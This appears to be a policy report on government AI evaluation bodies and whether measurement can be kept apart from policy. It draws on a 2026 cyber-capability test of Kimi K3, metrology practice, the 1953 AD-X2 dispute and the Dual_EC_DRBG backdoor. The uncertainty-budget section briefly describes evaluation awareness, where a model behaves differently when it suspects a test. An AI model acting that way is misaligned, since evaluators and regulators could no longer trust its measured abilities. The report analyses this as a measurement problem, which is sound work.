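# Separating measurement from policy in government AI evaluation bodies

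## What AI evaluation bodies do and where policy enters

An AI evaluation body is a public institution that tests advanced AI models and reports what they can do. Britain and the United States set up the first in 2023, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name. The group is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*.

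Several of the member bodies describe their work as measurement or as help with technical standards, and leave policy to others. This distinction matters when governments change. A new government has no reason to want a different test result if the result is like the length of a table, and the people who produced it can carry on with their work. But the government may want to revisit any political choices that went into the result. Whether a body that calls its work measurement can stay politically neutral therefore depends on where policy enters an evaluation.

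### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, with a reported result. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

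One was ExploitBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) from Carnegie Mellon University. The model has to turn each of 41 known weaknesses in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the strongest models did on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, roughly 20 hours' work for a human expert. The evaluators gave the model initial access to the network and ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

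Any government AI evaluation involves five decisions: what to test, how to test it, where to set the threshold, what happens if it is crossed, and what to publish.

**What to test.** The two institutes chose cyberattack as the subject of their test and a Chinese model as the system to test. Both choices fit the mandate of the American centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards bureau. The current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, covers "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, along with the capabilities of "adversary" systems.

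A subject such as cyberattack is still too vague to measure. In metrology, the science of measurement, the quantity to be measured is called the measurand, and it needs a full specification. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks like those in AISI's own collection. The 16-minute figure has no definite meaning without those conditions. The specification also needs the exact version of the model. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a later Anthropic model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts; a newer version under the same name completed it in six.

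A test may measure a well-specified quantity and still have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures what its users claim. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its builders deliberately included. The two institutes therefore limited their conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

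A model's results depend on how it is tested, because models do better with more time, better instructions and better tools. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model to show its full ability. AISI capped its timed tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks under the cap but solved it on every attempt without the cap. The cap is useful to an official who wants to know how fast models are improving, but an official who wants to know the worst an attacker could do has good reason to drop it. In the Kimi K3 study, the evaluators switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their maximum ability, although the public versions run with those safeguards on.

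NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's guidance for outside testers, puts the reason for an evaluation first, on the grounds that it shapes every later choice, from the benchmark to the scoring. It also warns that automatic grading can pull evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. People outside government can also make these choices. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale, a private company, produced a chemistry benchmark called DualChem to help federal agencies judge the risk from AI models.

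The choice of method also determines how much a result can support. Measurement uncertainty is a stated range of values that the measurand could reasonably have, given the result. For one success in ten attempts, the standard exact calculation for a proportion gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 45%. For six in ten, it gives about 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap, so the completion counts leave considerable uncertainty about how far apart Kimi K3 and the newer Anthropic model are. The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a combined scale of cyber ability, on which a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400), so a lead of about 120 points doubles the odds. Kimi K3 has a wider interval on this scale than other models because its position is based on ExploitBench alone. Intervals like these reflect the limited number of tasks and attempts, but do not account for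 how closely the simulated network resembles a real one.

A threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which some consequence, such as a restriction, should follow. The Kimi K3 assessment ranks the model against its rivals and has no threshold. The US government does have one for another purpose. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a classified process for benchmarking cyber capability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

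No test can set that level. A test can establish that a model gets to step 17 of 32, but whether step 17 is too far depends on how much damage people will tolerate and what they would give up to avoid it. Evaluators also need a rule, fixed beforehand, for deciding cases where the result's range of uncertainty includes the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the order the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outsider is in a position to catch an error. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that the agencies keep the final decision.

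The assessment of Kimi K3 did not call for any consequences. Moonshot later released the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so anyone with enough hardware can run it (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). Under the executive order, a developer whose model crosses the NSA's threshold may choose whether to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

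Regulators in older fields separate risk assessment, which estimates how large a danger is, from risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. The Kimi K3 tests contribute to a risk assessment, but a complete one would also need estimates of how many attackers would use the model and how many real networks are as exposed as the simulated one. Giving the government 30 days of access or restricting a model's sale is risk management. Setting the threshold is harder to classify because it requires both measurements and a view about how much harm is acceptable. Much of the dispute over neutrality is about who should set it.

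**What to publish.** The two institutes released the Kimi K3 results on 23 July, a week after the model came out. Evaluators have technical reasons to withhold some material. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal to be as open as possible, except about material such as weapons-related test questions and methods of defeating safeguards. Governments may have other reasons. In June, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed accounts that the administration had told the American centre to stop publishing reports on leading models. The Kimi K3 assessment still appeared six weeks later. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration completed its own framework for testing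 models in August but had not released it by September.

### The main bodies and their powers

The American centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests models and helps with standards but cannot impose duties on anyone. Its mandate from NIST covers voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations, guidelines, and help for companies that want to develop voluntary standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Commerce Secretary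 Howard Lutnick described the limits of the centre's role in 2025 by saying "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would establish the centre in law.

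AISI, the British institute, also cannot compel companies to take part in its tests and relies on their consent. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has evaluated models since November 2023 in areas relevant to national security and public safety. In October 2026, AISI also published guidance on the technical practices it believes AI developers most urgently need, but developers have no legal duty to follow it. On cyber risk, AISI supplies the evidence and works with a separate agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses.

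The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can test models, and the Commission can act through it to impose duties and penalties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the office's powers under the EU's AI Act in order of severity. The office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that extends to source code (Article 92), and require a company to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the office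 prefers to begin with talks, called "technical compliance dialogues", and keeps the formal powers in reserve.

### How voluntary standards gain force

A voluntary standard is an agreed specification or method that no law requires anyone to follow, such as a guideline on how to run and report an automated test. It can become binding without any change to its wording.

Policy can enter through procurement. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation at the point of purchase. If an agency makes a test a condition of sale, a developer has no legal duty to take it but can't make the sale without it. Private contracts have a similar effect. If a bank writes a standard into its terms for buying an AI system, a supplier that departs from the standard is in breach of contract, and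 the bank can go to court.

Legislators and regulators can also attach legal weight to a voluntary text. Companies choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission has promised signatories greater trust and told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, as Christoph explains, and it can turn commitments that a company offers during a dialogue into legal obligations. NAAIMES points out that one of the code's appendices requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, so a poorly designed test is a compliance problem for a signatory as well as a scientific one.

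Pressure can partly substitute for legal powers. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no licensing requirement, and the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), from another law firm, advises that taking part may become an industry norm. Developers also have a reason to take part because the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to consider this episode alongside the order, and companies deciding whether to volunteer will probably consider it too. An evaluation body without legal powers may therefore still set the terms on which companies do business, so its technical choices deserve scrutiny.

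### What "politically neutral" means

People use the phrase for at least three properties. The first is that, once the question is fixed, the body would give the same answer whoever governed. The second is that nobody chose the questions to serve a partisan aim. The third is that all parties trust the body, which describes the audience more than the work.

A measurement can give the same result under any government even if politics influences the choice of what to measure. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is probably such a result, since any competent team with the same network, budget and number of attempts should get a similar figure under any president. Institutes answering to two governments put their names to the figure, but they worked together, so neither checked the other independently. The choice of questions is less detached from politics. CAISI's *International Consensus and Open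 Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* (2026) commends "gold-standard measurement science", but also states that the centre takes part in the international network to advance practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That purpose is political but not obviously partisan, since both American parties might endorse it. It can affect which models the centre tests without making any score incorrect.

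Trust in an evaluation body can also change independently of its results and its choice of questions. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie took the survival of the American centre's core mission under a new name in 2025 as a sign of bipartisan support. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the findings "could be altered or muted", according to the story ABC News carried, while others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. A body can lose its standing over such a suspicion even if nobody has altered a result. From here on, this report uses "politically neutral" to mean sameness of result, and refers to the choice of questions and trust from all parties by those names.

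There are four recurring positions on separating measurement from policy. Some people think an evaluation body stays neutral, and survives changes of government, if it only measures and leaves thresholds and consequences to others. Critics reply that measurement already involves policy choices, because anyone who designs a test has to decide which mistakes would be worse. Others think governments should write the policy choices down before testing starts, so that evaluators can apply them without making new ones. A fourth group wants elected officials to control those choices openly, because voters can remove politicians but not the head of a laboratory.

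## The case for a body that only measures

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued for the first of these positions to an audience of technology companies in July 2025. He said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for testing the safety of models. He objected in particular to tests for "x-risk", the existential risk that some people think AI poses to humanity. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, he said NIST needed "to go back to basics", by which he meant setting standards and doing "critical metrology or measurement science around AI models". NIST would work out what a good evaluation looks like, and each industry would choose its own metrics and run any evaluations it wanted. Kratsios told the same audience that it was not the government's role to write such standards for finance, according to MeriTalk.

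Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, reached a similar conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity* (2024), while a Democrat was still president. He argues that a verdict on a particular AI system matters a great deal to the system's maker and its rivals, so if NIST has to issue such verdicts, people will have "clear incentives to try to produce or influence the outcome". He expects the lobbying to damage NIST's objectivity and scientific standing, and he fears for the agency's century of neutral work in other fields.

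His main example is weaker than the argument. In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to a senior post at the AI Safety Institute. They disliked Christiano's links to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk from AI seriously. The quarrel was about who would lead the institute and which dangers it would study, and nobody alleged that anyone had tried to influence a test result.

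The two men also want different things measured. McBride would have NIST supply methods and tools for others to apply to particular systems. Kratsios complained mostly about what the tests covered. The White House's AI Action Plan, released the day before he spoke, recommended that the American centre build evaluations for national security. NIST's list of the centre's work since then includes assessments of named models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, as well as the assessment of Kimi K3. McBride's worry about incentives applies to these assessments too, although a Chinese company probably has less influence in Washington than an American one.

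Under both versions, a new government could change policy without changing the laboratory. American risk regulators have aimed for a similar division between science and policy since a 1983 report known as the Red Book recommended it. Some philosophers of science doubt that any test can be free of policy judgements. But measurement has a strong record of getting rivals to agree, and the case for a body that only measures depends on whether AI evaluators can adopt the practices behind that record.

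### How metrology earns agreement

Governments that distrust each other accept each other's measurements of length, mass and voltage. They can do so because metrologists have developed several ways to check a result without trusting the person who produced it.

Metrologists use units that nobody controls. Since 2019 all the units of the international system have rested on fixed values of natural constants. A metre, for example, is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Before 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris, and every other country had to compare its own copy with it.

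A factory cannot easily check a gauge against the definition of the metre, so laboratories connect the gauge to the unit through traceability, an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty. The factory compares its gauge with a reference block, a calibration laboratory has compared that block with a better one, and the chain ends at a national institute that realises the metre directly.

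A laboratory calculates the uncertainty at each link from an uncertainty budget. The standard method is in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, first published in 1993 and known to metrologists as the GUM. The budget lists everything that could affect the result, with a standard uncertainty *u* and a sensitivity *c* for each item. The sensitivity is how far the result moves when that item changes by one unit. If the items are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of all the (*cu*)² terms.

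Suppose a laboratory compares a 100 mm steel block with a reference block. The reference block's certificate contributes 30 nanometres of uncertainty, and the scatter of repeated readings contributes 20. Steel of that length expands by about 1,150 nanometres per degree, so an uncertainty of 0.05 degrees in the temperature difference between the blocks contributes about 58. The combined uncertainty is √(30² + 20² + 58²), or 68 nanometres. Laboratories usually double this to get an interval with roughly 95% coverage, here 137 nanometres either way. Repeating the reading a thousand times would shrink only the contribution from scatter, which is the smallest of the three. The GUM requires laboratories to include the other two, estimating them from certificates, past data or expert knowledge.

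National institutes then test each other's claims. They send the same object to each participating laboratory in turn, and each reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing the others' results. A common score is the difference between a laboratory's value and the reference value, divided by √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²), where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the expanded (doubled) uncertainties of the two values. A score between −1 and 1 means the result is consistent with the claimed uncertainty. If the laboratory in the example were 250 nanometres off a reference value known to within 60, it would score about 1.7 and have to find a fault or admit to a larger uncertainty. Since 1999 national institutes have recognised each other's certificates on the basis of such comparisons, and the American, Chinese and Russian institutes all take part.

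### What AI evaluation has so far

AI evaluation has no defined unit. Evaluators report the percentage of tasks a model solves, or the length of the tasks it can handle, measured by how long they take a human. Both measures depend on the set of tasks. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the American centre, Keller, Steed and Bergman concede that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". They list unsolved problems, including how to establish construct validity, choose a human baseline and combine results from different tests.

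NIST has made some progress on defining what evaluations measure. In February 2026 it published AI 800-3, a statistical guide that separates two quantities evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always solves half of a benchmark's 200 questions and always fails the other half. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and running the test again would give the same result. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the estimate of its accuracy on that pool has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 57%.

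The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can decide whether one model beats another. NIST's *New Report* reports that results from 22 models on three benchmarks showed that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The guide recommends a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method often gives narrower uncertainty intervals but needs more assumptions about the data. It can also separate variation between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid, but they answered each table question more consistently.

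A buyer would want to know whether a model fails consistently. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University point out that a model which always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to work around than one which fails a different 30% each time. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

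Uncertainty budgets are still being developed. The main attempt is AI 800-2, NIST's guide to running automated benchmarks, which NIST released in January 2026 as a draft of voluntary guidance for public comment (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Its statistical advice draws on NIST's general guidance on measurement uncertainty. In the draft, NIST identifies two sources of random variation, the model's varying answers and the choice of test questions, and warns that the statistics may leave out others, such as the wording of the prompt. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to measure those effects by rewording prompts, reordering data and deliberately introducing faults.

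A GUM-style budget for an AI evaluation would need more entries. One is elicitation, since nobody knows how much better a model would have done with another month's work on its instructions and tools. Another is evaluation awareness, because a model, unlike a steel block, may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any sign of this awareness in the model's written output, but it accepts that a model may show no sign and that measuring hidden awareness is an open problem.

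**Traceability** has no real counterpart in AI evaluation. Evaluators can keep good records, and NAAIMES advises them to log the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact code. The provider matters because companies that host the same model can run it in compressed or misconfigured forms with materially different abilities. NAAIMES suggests catching this by checking early results against the developer's own scores or other published evaluations. That is sensible, but if evaluators use the developer's scores, their reference comes partly from the company they are testing.

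A shared set of secret test questions would be a better reference. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which it calls a "sequestered testbed". Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data the models have never seen and scores them all the same way. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports NIST's caution that early scores on so few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere. Unlike a metre, even a secret test becomes less useful over time, because once the best models all score near the top, their scores no longer show which is better.

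Comparisons between laboratories have barely begun. For their first joint exercise, members of the international network tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Since each institute can hold an identical copy, such a model could serve as the reference object that metrologists send from one laboratory to the next. But NIST recorded that the members used the exercise to discuss their methods and did not aim at novel results. AI evaluators have no standing system in which each institute submits a result and its uncertainty without seeing the others' results, then has to explain any discrepancy.

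The network has moved further towards common procedures. In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, its members dropped "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation. Seven months later the members finished their first best-practice document. It requires evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts and settings when they are trying to find out the most a model can do. It also tells them to tune those prompts on one part of the test, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, and to take the reported score from the rest. The network calls failing to separate the two sets of questions one of the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation.

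The same document leaves out much of what governments want to know. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, how to attack a model's safeguards, or how to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone compared with, say, a web search. It also excludes tests of AI agents, which take many steps by themselves, although NAAIMES thinks much of its advice carries over. The simulated network attack run by the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 as an agent. AISI expects NAAIMES to turn to agents next. NIST is taking comments on a draft about uplift until February 2027.

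NIST is also promoting tests that organisations design around their own objectives. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which NIST published in August 2026, describes a draft method for building them. This fits Kratsios's wish to let each industry choose its metrics, and it may well be what a hospital or a bank needs. But it does little to help rivals agree, because each would have a well-run test of something different. Under the American centre's mandate, staff must also ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards for super intelligence, according to NIST, whereas metrologists won foreign trust by adopting units that no country dominates.

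AI evaluation therefore has a growing literature on method, a first attempt at secret common tests, and very few ways for an outsider to settle a dispute between two laboratories. This makes it easier for a government that dislikes a result to find a competent person to say it is wrong. Even a field with good methods and a century of chemistry behind it can be vulnerable to this, as NIST discovered in 1953.

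### The battery additive dispute of 1953

The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, tested some commercial products for other government agencies and nearly lost its independence over one of them. In 1952 its tests for regulators cost $25,000, or 0.05% of its budget, according to NIST's history of the affair, *Testing Can Be Troublesome*.

When a lead-acid car battery is left discharged for a long time, hard crystals of lead sulfate grow on its plates and make it difficult to charge. Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer and bulldozer operator from California, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said would revive such batteries. The bureau's chemists found that it was almost entirely magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt) and sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt). They had tested similar mixtures for decades and never found a benefit. Ritchie's customers insisted that the powder worked,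 but his instructions also told them to charge the battery slowly, which can revive a battery without any powder.

Bureau policy was to test brand-name products only for government agencies and not to name them in public. In 1950 the director, Edward Condon, made an exception and let the National Better Business Bureau, a private body funded by companies, print the finding that AD-X2 did not work. It distributed 50,000 copies. Newsweek and several trade magazines then ran articles favourable to AD-X2, and a powerful agency seemed to be crushing a small firm. Ritchie got his distributors to write to their senators, and in the second half of 1951 twenty-eight senators wrote to the bureau.

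Allen Astin, who succeeded Condon, tried to end the argument in 1952 with a test that Ritchie had helped to design. The bureau's staff treated a randomly chosen half of a set of batteries with AD-X2, and only Astin knew which. The powder had no beneficial effect, and a panel that included Ritchie's own people could not tell treated plates from untreated ones. Ritchie rejected the result, calling a late change to when the acid was diluted "a ruinous deviation". The two sides had agreed to the change but had not written it down.

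In December 1952 the staff of a Senate committee on small business released the results of a rival test from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A chemist who advised both Ritchie and the committee said the MIT work supported the manufacturer's claims. The committee's press release left out a comment by one of the MIT professors, who could not say that the effects would help a battery in normal use. When the bureau repeated the work, it found that MIT had used very dilute acid, like that in a nearly flat battery. The bureau could confirm only one of the eight reported effects, smaller bubbles during charging, which ordinary salts also produced.

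By then President Eisenhower had taken office. His commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had been a director of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. In February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the bureau's tests, stopped Ritchie's mail on grounds of fraud, and Weeks helped persuade the postmaster general to suspend the order three days later. In March his department barred the bureau from giving the public any information about battery additives. On 24 March an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, asked Astin to resign, a demand no previous director of the bureau had faced after a change of administration.

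Weeks explained himself to the Senate committee a week later, saying the bureau had not been objective enough because its scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place". His better argument was that an agency that officially neither approves nor condemns products could still ruin a small business, because other agencies acted on its findings. In April the National Bureau of Standards completed its full *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), whose cover stated that only the Commerce Department could release it.

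Within days, the American Physical Society and the Federation of American Scientists protested, newspapers attacked Weeks, and as many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. Some of them worked on guided missiles, and the head of the bureau's weapons work warned that losing them would set back a programme worth billions of dollars. Weeks had also promised an outside review, but Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to organise a study of the battery tests unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. Two weeks later, Astin spoke to about 500 fellow physicists about the bureau's values, as APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) recounts.

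The Academy's committee of eleven scientists called the bureau's tests "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was "without merit" (*Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS*, Physics Today, December 1953). Weeks kept Astin on, and Astin ran the bureau until 1969.

### What saved the bureau

The bureau's results did not persuade the politicians. The historian Joseph Martin (2025) shows that several senators trusted experienced mechanics and repeat customers more than a laboratory. Astin told them that a laboratory test was the more practical kind, because it let him control everything except the additive. They heard an expert asking for the trust that was in dispute. The committee concluded that it was still an open question whether AD-X2 worked. The Post Office cited that view when it cancelled the fraud order, which left Ritchie free to sell his powder. As far as NIST's historians can tell, the department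 never lifted its ban on distributing the bureau's published findings.

Martin concludes that scientists won a "political and institutional victory" by organising. The timing supports him, because Weeks had evidently settled the political question before he had the scientific answer. Martin cites a Federation of American Scientists bulletin headlined "Astin affair resolved", dated 23 August 1953, and says the Academy released its reports in October.

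The bureau still needed good results. It came through the review that Weeks had promised because it had run blind tests with untreated batteries for comparison and kept its data. If its work had been sloppy, the review would have lost it its allies. But Weeks changed his mind under pressure from people who had something he needed, such as the Academy's cooperation or a working missile programme.

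Luck also helped. Members of the committee that oversaw the bureau had doubts about Astin and at first considered using the dispute to replace him. But he was so mild and obviously honest that even a hostile chairman said he would like him as a friend. Condon, an outspoken liberal whom anti-communist politicians had hounded from the post in 1951, would probably have been harder to defend. The missile work was also a coincidence, and the bureau could not have relied on it again, because the government soon moved about 2,000 of the bureau's staff to new military laboratories, partly as a result of the affair.

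The dispute supports McBride's warning about verdicts on named products, as does an earlier one. In 1946 the governor of Georgia complained on behalf of people who wanted to sell a waterproof paint called Aquella, and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace retracted a letter in which Condon had corrected false claims about the paint. Nobody had questioned the bureau's measurements. The sellers of paint and battery powder would have had much less to attack in a body that published test methods and never applied them.

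This case gives less support to the broader claim that a body stays safe if it has no power to regulate. The bureau had no such power, but when Astin told the Senate committee, "We are a fact finding organization," Senator Homer Ferguson replied, in effect, that fact-finding plus a Post Office fraud order amounted to regulation. An AI evaluation body whose results feed into federal purchasing or export controls would face the same objection. If it stops testing particular models to avoid this, someone else will have to run the tests and deal with the lobbying.

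### A standard with a hidden weakness

A body that only writes standards can also go wrong, as NIST did with Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Encryption software uses random numbers to make secret keys, so an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can read the messages. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, and Dual_EC_DRBG was the one that came from the National Security Agency.

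The generator relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points where multiplying a point by a whole number is easy but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the digits of the first coordinate of *sQ*, then replaces *s* with the first coordinate of *sP*.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From one block of output, that person can recover *sQ* by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *s*(*dQ*), which equals *sP*, and its first coordinate is the generator's next secret number. The person can use a little more output to find the right candidate and then predict everything the generator will produce.

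Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed this out publicly in August 2007. NIST had not explained how the NSA chose the points, and it kept the method in the standard. Users could in principle generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened a 2006 standard, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it removed the method in April 2014. Nobody has published *d*, so the evidence that the NSA had it consists of the leaked documents and a design that is hard to explain otherwise.

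The standard was politically neutral by this report's definition. NIST published it under a Republican president and kept it under a Democrat, and it produced the same numbers under both. It survived the change of government because neither administration objected to it, which is not evidence that it was sound. Weeks had attacked the bureau publicly, over a result that other scientists could examine and defend. The NSA influenced NIST through expertise that NIST trusted and had too little of itself, and the outsiders who noticed the problem could not make NIST act.

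NIST's reforms dealt with that weakness. A panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, reviewed its work in 2014 and urged it to hire more cryptographers and to feel free to reject the NSA's advice, which the law still requires it to seek. In 2016 NIST adopted a written process for cryptographic standards, with public drafts, public comments and more openness about the NSA's role. When it chose new encryption methods to withstand quantum computers, it invited proposals from around the world and let researchers attack them in public for years before it published the first standards in 2024. NIST's cryptography process does not extend to the classified cyber benchmarks that the US government now uses for AI models.

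## The case that measurement already contains policy

The battery sellers and the NSA both stood to gain from what NIST published. Some philosophers of science think a laboratory faces a policy problem even when nobody pressures it, because its scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. If these philosophers are right, a body that only measures cannot avoid making some policy.

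### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its standard form in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, which appeared in January 1953, two months before the Commerce Department asked Astin to resign. ("Qua" means "in the role of".) It has four steps:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain.
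3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in ethical terms.

Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison should want much more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Statisticians also decide how much evidence to require when they choose a significance level. At the 5% level, a scientist will report an effect one time in twenty when there is none, and no theorem shows that 5% is a better choice than 1%.

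On Rudner's argument, evaluators make a value judgement when they decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose a model fails a simulated network attack in all ten runs. The exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from zero to about 31%. An evaluator who reports that the model "cannot" complete the attack has decided that ten failures are enough, and should probably want more runs if a company will release the model on the strength of the report. Rudner thought little of the more familiar argument that scientists make a value judgement when they choose what to study, because an opponent can reply that this choice comes before the science begins. A government's decision to test a Chinese model is a choice of this kind.

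Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, accepted the reasoning but drew the opposite lesson in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is instead of accepting any, and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the whole batch is free of live virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs a higher probability than a vet inoculating a pet monkey, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which of them will use the vaccine. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis for everyone, the doctor may take too great a risk. If the scientist applies the doctor's standard to everyone, the vet throws away good vaccine. Both can decide sensibly if the scientist gives them the probability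 and they apply their own standards. Kratsios and McBride want a similar arrangement for NIST.

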